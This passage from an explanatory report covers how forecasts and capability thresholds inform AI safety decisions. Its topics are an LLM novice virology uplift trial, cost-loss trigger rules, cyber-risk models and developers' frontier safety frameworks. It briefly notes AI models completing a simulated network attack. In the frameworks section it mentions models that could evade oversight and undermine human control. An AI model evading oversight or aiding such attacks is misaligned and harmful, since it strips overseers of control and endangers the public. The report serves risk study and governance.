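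The trial is more informative about the groups' success rates than about the ratio between them. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's true rate. This excludes both the overall median forecast and the superforecasters' median. A similar calculation excludes an advantage for the LLM group of more than about seven percentage points, whereas the forecasters' medians for the two groups were 15 points apart. LLMs could still have doubled the success rate, because doubling a very low rate adds only a few percentage points.

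METR (2026), an essay by one of the trial's authors, counts the internet-only result as a contribution in itself because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do unaided. With this baseline, a later trial in which 20% of people with LLMs succeeded would be much easier to interpret.

### Stated and actual changes of mind

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 under different results of a repeat trial with newer models. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. Risk rises almost linearly, by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the success rate. A tenfold increase in the success rate, from 5% to 50%, therefore goes with only roughly four times the risk. This is reasonable because the question also covers laboratory accidents and releases by trained people,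 neither of which depends on what novices can do.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

If the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to move up or down, a split this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the downward movement is probably not just chance. The size of the movement is less certain, because Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in one place and 0.2% in another, so leaving out a dozen people may change the median as much as the trial did.

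Readers can only roughly check whether the forecasters reacted as they had said they would. The institute set out to record in advance how the forecasters would respond to different results, which would allow a comparison person by person. However, Parry and colleagues published group medians for the hypothetical repeat trial, not the individual answers about the 2025 trial.

On the straight line, the median forecast of a 27% success rate corresponds to a risk of about 0.75%, and a 5% rate corresponds to 0.3%. By that standard, the disappointing result should have reduced the risk estimate by 60%, but the median risk estimate fell by only a third. However, the forecasters started at 0.3% rather than 0.75%, as if they had already expected the LLM group to do badly.

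One person could give those answers consistently only if she was sure that the LLM group would do badly. For a group, the mismatch could come from comparing the medians of different people, or from the difference between a trial of 2025 models and one of 2026 models. It could also mean that people give higher risks when asked to picture a capable AI than when simply asked about 2028. If so, part of the rise in a conditional forecast comes from the way researchers ask, and forecasts will rise by less than that when the indicator is actually observed.

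Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions about the trial. Six of them (40%) lowered their risk estimate, the same share as in the larger group (26 of 65). The result should have surprised the best forecasters less and given them less reason to change their minds. Fifteen is a small number, and even these forecasters may have expected more than 5%, but the match suggests that something besides surprise affected the estimates. They had all just seen what the rest of the group thought, which may have influenced them.

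Forecasters lowered their estimates of whether novices could make a virus from start to finish much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk. The trial came close to measuring what novices could do, but many other things would have to happen before a novice's success led to 100,000 deaths. Lowering the outbreak estimates by as much would have been an overreaction.

### The virology test, before and after

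The later panel also allows a rough check of the epidemic study's 1.5%. Here are the two panels side by side:

| | Epidemic study | Trial forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | 47 experts and 30 superforecasters |
| Outcome in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
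| Had an LLM matched the virologists? | Most expected this after 2030 | Yes, by April 2025 |
| Median risk | 0.3% (experts) | 0.3% (everyone) |
| Median risk if an LLM matched them | 1.5% (experts) | Condition already met |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran both studies. If the first panel's conditional forecast described how people in the field would react, the second panel should have answered about 1.5%. Its median answer was 0.3%. The novices' failure cannot explain the difference, because the second panel answered before seeing the trial's results, when its median forecast for the LLM group was still 27%. Three-quarters of the panel's answers were at or below 1%, so the low figure is not peculiar to the median.

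It would be premature to conclude that the indicator appeared without changing anyone's estimate, mainly because the two panels consisted of different people. Forecasters who put the risk at 0.06% before the virology result and multiplied it by five afterward would also arrive at 0.3%. Nobody asked the second panel what it had thought earlier, and opinions about this risk vary so much that one panel could easily be more skeptical than another.

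Some respondents may not have known about the test result. Others may have thought that better safeguards had offset it, since the first panel had expected two strong safeguards to remove most of the added risk. The difference in outcomes doesn't help to explain the low figure, because counting $1 trillion in damage as well as deaths can only make the event more likely.

To show that the experts did not update as they had predicted, researchers would have to ask the original panel the original question again. They would first need to find out who knew about the virology result, tell those who didn't, and confirm that each respondent agreed it met the condition. They would then compare each person's new estimate with that person's earlier conditional forecast, and ask what other news had raised or lowered the estimate since then. If most of the informed experts still answered about 0.3% and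 could name nothing that had offset the test result, the conditional forecast of 1.5% would have been a poor prediction of their own beliefs.

When the next indicator appears, researchers would do better to tell a randomly chosen half of the panel immediately and question both halves at the same time. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure the effect of the news separately from that of other events in the meantime. It is probably too late to do this for the virology test, because too many experts have already heard about it.

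Even a confirmed failure to update wouldn't show that the experts were stubborn, because they may have decided that the test measured less than they once thought. In that case, the 1.5% was the mistake and 0.3% is the more considered view.

### Why a high score may not help a novice

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Participants in the trial could use o3, but several things could have kept its performance on those questions from improving their laboratory work.

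One difference is that novices have to write their own questions, while experts write the questions in tests like this one, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Although all participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, 40% of those in the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

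*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a computer-based trial with no laboratory work. Novices spent up to 13 hours on sets of biology questions and problems. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. So novices can gain a lot from an LLM on computer-based tasks, though they often don't get everything it can do.

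The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is practical skill, often called tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. Participants in Active Site's trial seem to have felt this too, since both groups named YouTube, where videos can show techniques that are hard to convey in text, as their most helpful resource.

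But the results for the individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. LLMs gave the clearest advantage in growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling. They gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which starts with planning on a computer, where a language model should be strongest.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of the 77 people with LLMs, 60 requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many of the 56 people had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right parts in their final attempt, 29 of those also used a method that could work, and 12 succeeded. So at most 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed because of the practical work, whereas the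 original count implied that 44 of 56 did. The models had often given wrong planning advice.

This changes what the trial implies about later models, because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can improve someone's manual skill. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded as often as the 29, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is optimistic, since people who planned well were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Better planning would also have had a limited effect on the main measure. Only 18% of the LLM group produced the virus, so if that rate had stayed the same, at most 18% could have completed all three tasks, well short of the 27% forecast.

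Test designers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Existing tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. A score on the new tasks should be better evidence of whether a model could help in the lab, but it still wouldn't measure whether a novice could use that help.

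### Does the trial understate the risk?

Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. This evidence is about the quality of the models' advice, so it supports a prediction about novices but does not test it.

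Other researchers question how much protection inexperience offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people can learn basic techniques in weeks but need years to develop the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that treating both as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of novices without LLMs managed to grow cells, many more than its designers had expected. But no more than 18% of either group completed either of the other core tasks. The argument is also more relevant to the total risk than to AI's share of it, because an LLM has less to add if novices can learn a skill from videos.

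Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to watch. People with training can ask precise questions and discard bad answers, so LLMs may help them well before helping beginners. If so, uplift among novices would be a late indicator. METR accepts that the trial addresses only one route to harm and calls for studies of experts. These are harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

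In some ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, and the trial removed safety classifiers that a person acting alone might face. However, a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

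The trial was also slow. It took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and the results came out six months after the last session. METR counts four new leading models that appeared while the trial was running. METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model, but only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. *Active Site*, the MATS research program's page about the group, describes a planned simulation that could run on every new model and help forecast when real-world uplift will increase.

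The forecasters had seen the 2025 results and expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of an LLM group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of five successes would fall in that range. That is one more than in 2025, and luck alone could easily produce two or three more or fewer. The 7% forecast looks too low for models released in 2026, because forecasters have often underestimated AI on tests and much of the failure on the DNA task came from bad planning. Parry and colleagues say they will be interested to see whether the results of a new trial exceed the forecasts, as benchmark results have.

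## How does a conditional forecast become a trigger for action?

If a new laboratory trial found that LLMs help novices more than forecasters expect, a government or an AI company would still have to decide whether to respond. A simple rule is to compare the forecast with the cost of a safeguard.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the harm were otherwise going to happen. If the harm has probability p, the safeguard prevents an average loss of p × L, so it is worth buying when:

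p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule, a safeguard that costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the harm has more than a 5% chance of happening.

Now suppose that the harm has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and that an indicator gives some warning of it. The indicator appears in 80% of the years in which the harm follows (its hit rate) and in 10% of the years in which no harm follows (its false-alarm rate). All these numbers are invented. In 10,000 such years:

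- The harm happens in 200 years, and the indicator appears in 160 of them.
- No harm happens in 9,800 years, and the indicator appears in 980 of them.

The indicator therefore appears in 1,140 years, and harm follows in 160 of them, so P(O|I) is about 14%. Harm also occurs in 40 of the other 8,860 years, so P(O|not I) is about 0.45%. The risk exceeds 5% only after the indicator appears, so the decision-maker should buy the safeguard only then.

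About six in seven of these alarms are false, yet acting on them still pays:

| Policy | Average yearly spending on safeguards | Average yearly losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Buy it every year | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Buy it when the indicator appears | $5.7 million | $4 million | $9.7 million |
| Buy it only when harm is coming (perfect foresight) | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

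The same indicator would not justify the same spending on a rarer harm that caused the same loss. If the base rate were 0.3%, as in the epidemic study, the risk after a signal would be only about 2.4%. But an epidemic would cause a far larger loss than $1 billion, which lowers the action threshold.

L should include only the loss that the safeguard would prevent. For example, the epidemic study's medians imply that two strong safeguards would remove only about 68% of the risk. If the $50 million safeguard were equally effective, it would prevent $680 million of the $1 billion loss, and the action threshold would rise from 5% to about 7.4%.

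McCaslin and colleagues ranked indicators by value of information, which does not account for the level of risk at which someone would act. If a sign raised the estimated risk from 2% to 4%, a forecaster would learn something, but anyone with a 5% threshold would still have no reason to act differently.

### Where to set the cut-off

If the indicator is a test score, someone has to decide which score counts as a signal. A lower cut-off catches more of the harms and raises more false alarms. Here are three possible cut-offs for the same invented test, with costs for two sizes of loss:

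| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Risk after a signal | Risk without one | Yearly cost if the loss is $1 billion | Yearly cost if it is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 6.1% | 0.15% | $16.7 million | $20.7 million |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.45% | $9.7 million | $25.7 million |
| High | 50% | 2% | 34% | 1.0% | $11.5 million | $51.5 million |

Harm follows one in three alarms at the high cut-off, a larger share than at the other cut-offs, but the high cut-off misses half the harms. The middle cut-off is cheapest for a $1 billion loss, and the low cut-off is cheapest for a $5 billion loss.

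With a base rate of b, lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as:

extra hit rate / extra false-alarm rate > ((1 − b) / b) × C / (L − C)

For the $1 billion loss, the right-hand side is 49 × 50/950, or about 2.6. Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one raises the hit rate by 30 points and the false-alarm rate by 8. That ratio, 3.75, is above 2.6, so the move is worthwhile. Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one has a ratio of only 0.75, which is too low. For the $5 billion loss, the right-hand side falls to about 0.5, and the second move becomes worthwhile too.

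### Lead time

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguard is ready as soon as someone orders it. If it takes months to build, the signal has to come before the capability becomes dangerous. Developers can arrange this with an alert threshold, a test score set below the capability threshold. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the alert threshold should be no higher than:

danger level / 2^((time to build + longest gap between tests) / doubling time)

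The time between tests matters because a model could cross the alert threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one.

Suppose that an AI system becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take people 16 hours, that the safeguards take eight months to build, and that the developer tests every four months. The developer needs 12 months' warning. If the task length doubles every four months, that is three doublings, and the alert threshold should be at two hours. If it doubles every seven months, 4.9 hours is low enough. (The two rates are the faster and slower trends that people have fitted to METR's time horizons. The other figures are invented.)

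A developer who plans for the slower rate would run out of time if the faster one occurred. AI would go from 4.9 hours to 16 in about 6.9 months, and the developer might not detect the 4.9-hour level until a test four months after AI reached it. That would leave less than three months for work that takes eight.

An alert set at an eighth of the danger level will sometimes go off years before the danger arrives, or when no danger is coming. Responding in stages reduces the harm from these early and false alarms. Planning and hiring cost little, so they can start at a low score, while delaying a product's release can require a higher one.

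Some measures jump too suddenly to serve as early-warning triggers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete the attack in any of its ten attempts. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Someone counting only completed attacks would have seen the best success rate rise from zero to 60% in two months. The average number of steps completed gave more warning, rising from 11 for a model released in November 2025 to 16 in February and 22 in April.

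Ten attempts is also a very small sample. Anterola and colleagues list the February models' success rates as below 5%, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests.

### Tuning a trigger on past crises

Hit rates and false-alarm rates normally come from a record of past events, which banking supervisors have. In a 1999 study of 20 countries, the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart looked at which economic indicators had behaved unusually around 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises. They chose each indicator's cut-off to minimize its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate.

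In the table of cut-offs above, that ratio is 0.32 for the low cut-off, 0.125 for the middle one and 0.04 for the high one. Minimizing it would select the high cut-off, which misses half the harms. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements later addressed this by considering only cut-offs that would have caught at least two-thirds of past crises. Here that would rule out the high cut-off and select the middle one.

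Their favored indicator was the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which private borrowing, as a share of the economy, exceeds its long-run trend. It became the guide for a rule in the Basel III banking standards of 2010. Under this guide, banks should start to hold extra capital when the gap passes two percentage points, and the amount should rise steadily until the gap reaches ten. Banks normally get up to a year's notice to raise the capital, so the committee that wrote the standards wanted the lower threshold to give two to three years' warning of a crisis. National regulators can depart from the formula when they think it is misleading.

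Even that record is small. If an indicator had preceded 21 of 26 crises, the 95% interval for its true hit rate would run from about 62% to 91%. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for them. AI developers could copy the gradual response and the allowance for notice, but they could not tune the trigger to past cases.

Engineers in other industries have estimated the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into smaller events with known frequencies. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which estimated the chance of each component failing and combined these estimates into a chance of catastrophe. They add that the approach fits AI poorly because it assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Two groups have nevertheless tried to adapt it to cyberattacks that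 use AI.

### From a test score to a risk estimate

The research organization SaferAI, which developed *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published a first set of results in December 2025: Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculate:

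expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of 14 tactics such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out. They assume that an attacker has to succeed at every step, and estimate each step's chance assuming the previous one succeeded. Where an attacker can try several techniques and needs only one to work, they calculate the chance that at least one does. For two independent techniques that each work 30% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

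Researchers first estimate every quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident reports, crime statistics and a specialist's review. Experts then estimate each quantity again for several levels of AI ability. A Monte Carlo simulation randomly draws a value for each quantity from an expert's stated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the total.

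A small invented case shows why modest changes add up:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success (three steps) | 50% × 40% × 50% = 10% | 60% × 50% × 60% = 18% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $78 million | 3.9 |

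No single quantity doubles, but the expected damage almost quadruples. A capability test that measured only one of the steps would miss most of this increase. Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the multipliers to see which quantity matters most, since logarithms turn the product into a sum. In the invented case, the chance of success accounts for about 43% of the increase and the number of attackers for 30%.

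In seven of the nine real models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In all nine, the expected damage was higher still with AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increase across the models, and the number of attempts was never the main cause. Most of the estimates came from simulated experts, which predicted that criminals would still be short of infrastructure and afraid of the police.

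The two exceptions, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, seem to result from the method. The simulated experts predicted that weak AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, so they excluded the rare, very large losses that had raised the average.

Human experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. Simulated experts also covered that model, and their estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as theirs. An error of that size could put a 1% risk at 10%, above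 a 5% action threshold.

The average total from the human estimates was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a few very high values pulled it up. If one of nine experts had a total 100 times that of each of the others, that expert would account for more than 90% of the average.

The link from benchmark to attack is weaker still. Of the two benchmarks, Cybench uses tasks from security competitions and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Neither tests whether AI can deceive people. Yet the largest estimated increase from the AI of 2025 was in phishing by amateurs, which depends on deception. That estimate may well be right, but it is based little on the benchmark scores that the method is supposed to translate.

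The models also leave out improvements in defense and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results are more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree.

It could soon be possible to test some of the estimates. The best AI model solved 55% of Cybench when the researchers ran their simulations, and Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% by July 2026. BountyBench scores were still low then. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a prediction that once AI can do all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will each carry out many more attacks in which they both encrypt and steal data. The increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Showing that AI caused it would be harder, because both AI and defenses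 will have changed by then.

### Linking the evidence in a network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to draw on a wider range of evidence. This is a graph whose nodes are quantities with several possible states and whose arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, though simple ones, so the two approaches differ mainly in emphasis. SaferAI keeps a chain of steps fixed and varies the AI, while Jackson and colleagues want a network that includes defenses, attackers' habits and the market for criminal tools, and that researchers update as new evidence arrives.

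Their illustration is phishing. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of emails written and targeted by AI, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing emails. Suppose that criminals use AI for 20% of phishing emails, and that spam filters let through 20% of the AI emails and 10% of the rest. (These three figures are invented.) The chance that an email gets through and the recipient clicks on it is:

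0.2 × 20% × 54% + 0.8 × 10% × 12% ≈ 3.1%

Multiplying the filters' average failure rate, 12%, by the average click rate, 20.4%, gives 2.4%. The correct figure is 3.12%, because emails written by AI are more likely both to get past the filters and to be clicked. A network with arrows from "written by AI" to both of the other nodes accounts for this. It can also be used to infer who wrote an email from whether it was clicked. If an employee has clicked on a phishing email, the chance that AI wrote it is 2.16/3.12, or about 69%, although AI wrote only 20% of the emails sent.

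Jackson and colleagues built only small trial networks and did not calculate the probability of crossing any threshold. They found plenty of evidence about phishing but no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, a step that SaferAI leaves to experts. Much of the evidence also has an uncertain connection to AI. For example, they report four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but ChatGPT appeared only halfway through that period. Security companies publish many of the figures and may exaggerate the threats their products address.

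They hope that probabilities will replace the yes-or-no cut-offs in current safety policies, which treat a model just below the cut-off as safe. A developer could use a network to see how close its model was to the cut-off. A cut-off would still be needed, because releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision and the cost-loss rule requires one, but it would apply to an estimated risk instead of a test score.

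### Should thresholds be capabilities or risks?

Most AI developers state their thresholds as capabilities. For example, the 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Critics of capability thresholds would prefer a limit such as "no more than a 1% yearly chance of $10 billion in damage."

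Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that capability is only one cause of harm. A capable model may do little damage if criminals can't get access to it or society has strengthened its defenses, so a threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict. It can also be too lax if several abilities that each fall below their thresholds are dangerous in combination. And a capability threshold gives no way to check whether its safeguards are sufficient. Regulators in other industries do set limits on risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

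The main argument for capability thresholds is that people can check them. Two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should get similar scores. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say that complete risk models are extremely difficult to build, and that a risk threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Current risk estimates are far from meeting that standard, as the tenfold gap between SaferAI's human and simulated experts shows. A developer that wants to release a model could also keep the estimated risk below the limit by choosing assumptions that look reasonable. Test scores are harder to manipulate in this way.

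Koessler and colleagues describe a method in which a developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would reach that limit. That level becomes the trigger. Suppose the limit is 5%, and experts put the risk at 1%, 3% and 9% for test scores of 40, 60 and 80. Linear interpolation puts the trigger at a score of about 67. If another group of experts thinks every risk is twice as high, their estimates put the trigger at 55.

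Setting a trigger score in advance seems the best available option. The experts will still disagree, but they can do so in public before the model exists, and the people who later run the test don't need to estimate any probabilities. The trigger will need revising when defenses or access change, because the same score will then indicate a different level of risk.

### A common floor for all developers

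Companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't easily compare them, and a company with strict rules may lose business to a laxer one. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum that would apply to every developer. They translate the companies' wording on cyberattacks into expected yearly harm, adjusted for how widely a model is available.

One calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage in defining a catastrophe. To keep the added damage below that threshold, a company would have to restrict access until criminals' effective use of the model fell to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

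The comparison is weak evidence about catastrophes. The Californian figure refers to a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, while about 73% of their total comes from large numbers of ordinary crimes such as phishing. The $1 billion limit is also only 0.2% of $500 billion, so any model that made cybercrime even slightly worse would exceed it. The researchers chose their own inputs for attack volumes, success rates and access, and assumed that AI does not help defenders. Even if AI defenses canceled out the whole increase in ordinary crime, $18 billion would remain, but that estimate depends on the same kind of inputs.

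Although the proposal begins with expected harm, its trigger is a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the 32-step network attack even once within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. The budget matters because models get further with more computing. The argument given for this threshold is that going from no completed attacks to some is a real change in what AI can do.

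The trigger requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky success from setting it off. But with the type of interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts). More attempts therefore make the trigger more sensitive. For example, a model with a true success rate of 5% would set it off in 40% of tests with ten attempts and 64% of tests with 20. Requiring a lower end above, say, 2% would prevent a single success in ten attempts from setting off the trigger, because the model would need at least two.

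For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching for a model that breaks the existing trend in the speed of AI progress, rather than using expected harm.

### Being ready to act

A trigger is useful only if someone can carry out the response. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block a coordinated response. They also think governments need to know well in advance who will act, and with what powers and money. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, and they failed against Covid.

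They instead look for responses that would help in many AI crises, so that less depends on predicting the right one. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 things a government might need to do, such as shutting down a deployed AI system. They judged that most could not be ready in time without preparation, and that coordination between institutions and countries was useful in the most scenarios. One or two people made each rating, so the ranking is only illustrative.

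The cost-loss rule helps separate the two kinds of spending. In the example at the start of this section, the risk was 0.45% even when the indicator did not appear. Any measure that costs less than 0.45% of the loss it would prevent, or $4.5 million for a $1 billion loss, is worth taking without waiting for the indicator. Emergency plans, legal powers and staff training may be cheap enough. Triggers are for measures that cost too much to take every year, such as holding back a model that is ready for release.

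## How well have indicators worked as AI developers' safety thresholds?

Anthropic adopted the first policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google soon followed, so we now have a short record of triggers in use. Each case can be judged by whether the indicator gave a clear result, did so in time, and avoided needless alarms, and whether the company then did what it had promised. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish.

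### From test results to safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also reviews a report on how well the safeguards work before advising on a release.

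Google, whose Gemini models come from Google DeepMind, uses more levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, defines three:

| Level | What it marks | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment | Judges how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| Tracked capability level | The model could contribute to significant harm, though not severe harm | Applies proportionate safeguards and assesses the remaining risk |
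| Critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Does the same, and also writes a safety case |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting.

Google introduced tracked levels in April 2026. Like alerts, they sit below the critical levels, but each marks a danger in its own right. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks.

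Developers don't always respond the same way when a model reaches a critical level. Google considers what rival models can do, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available with weaker protections. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company does it, they all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

Anthropic used a third design until February 2026. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold had to move up a level. ASL-3, for example, combined stronger protection against theft of the model with filters that blocked help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic described the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It planned to define those levels once it knew more about the models that would need them.

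### Where forecasts enter

Google's alert threshold depends on a forecast of how much a model may improve before the next assessment. Google does not say how likely that improvement has to be to set off the alert. An alert that goes off at a 5% chance will produce many more false alarms than one that goes off at 50%.

Experts also help Google set alert thresholds, judge how close a model is to a critical level, and estimate quantities that tests don't measure when Google assesses the risk left after safeguards. But Google doesn't require anyone to state P(O|I), the probability of a catastrophe if a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical contain no probabilities either. The panels described earlier have produced such probabilities since 2023, but the companies don't visibly use them in their thresholds.

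Anthropic's first policy relied more openly on prediction. It included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to let a model be scaled up between tests without crossing a threshold unnoticed. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had used observation and rough estimates.

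The same review reported that one round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Better tests may justify the longer interval, but it reduces lead time. By the formula in the previous section, if a capability doubles every four months, a developer that adds three months between tests has to set its alert about 40% lower.

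The European Union has gone furthest in asking developers for forecasts. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it divide each major risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They must explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts.

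That is a forecast of P(I), a kind of forecast that expert panels have often got wrong. It can still help a regulator plan, and the regulator can check it within a few years. It does not estimate the probability of harm once a model reaches the tier.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the EU's rules and California's law on advanced AI. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

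### Biology in 2025

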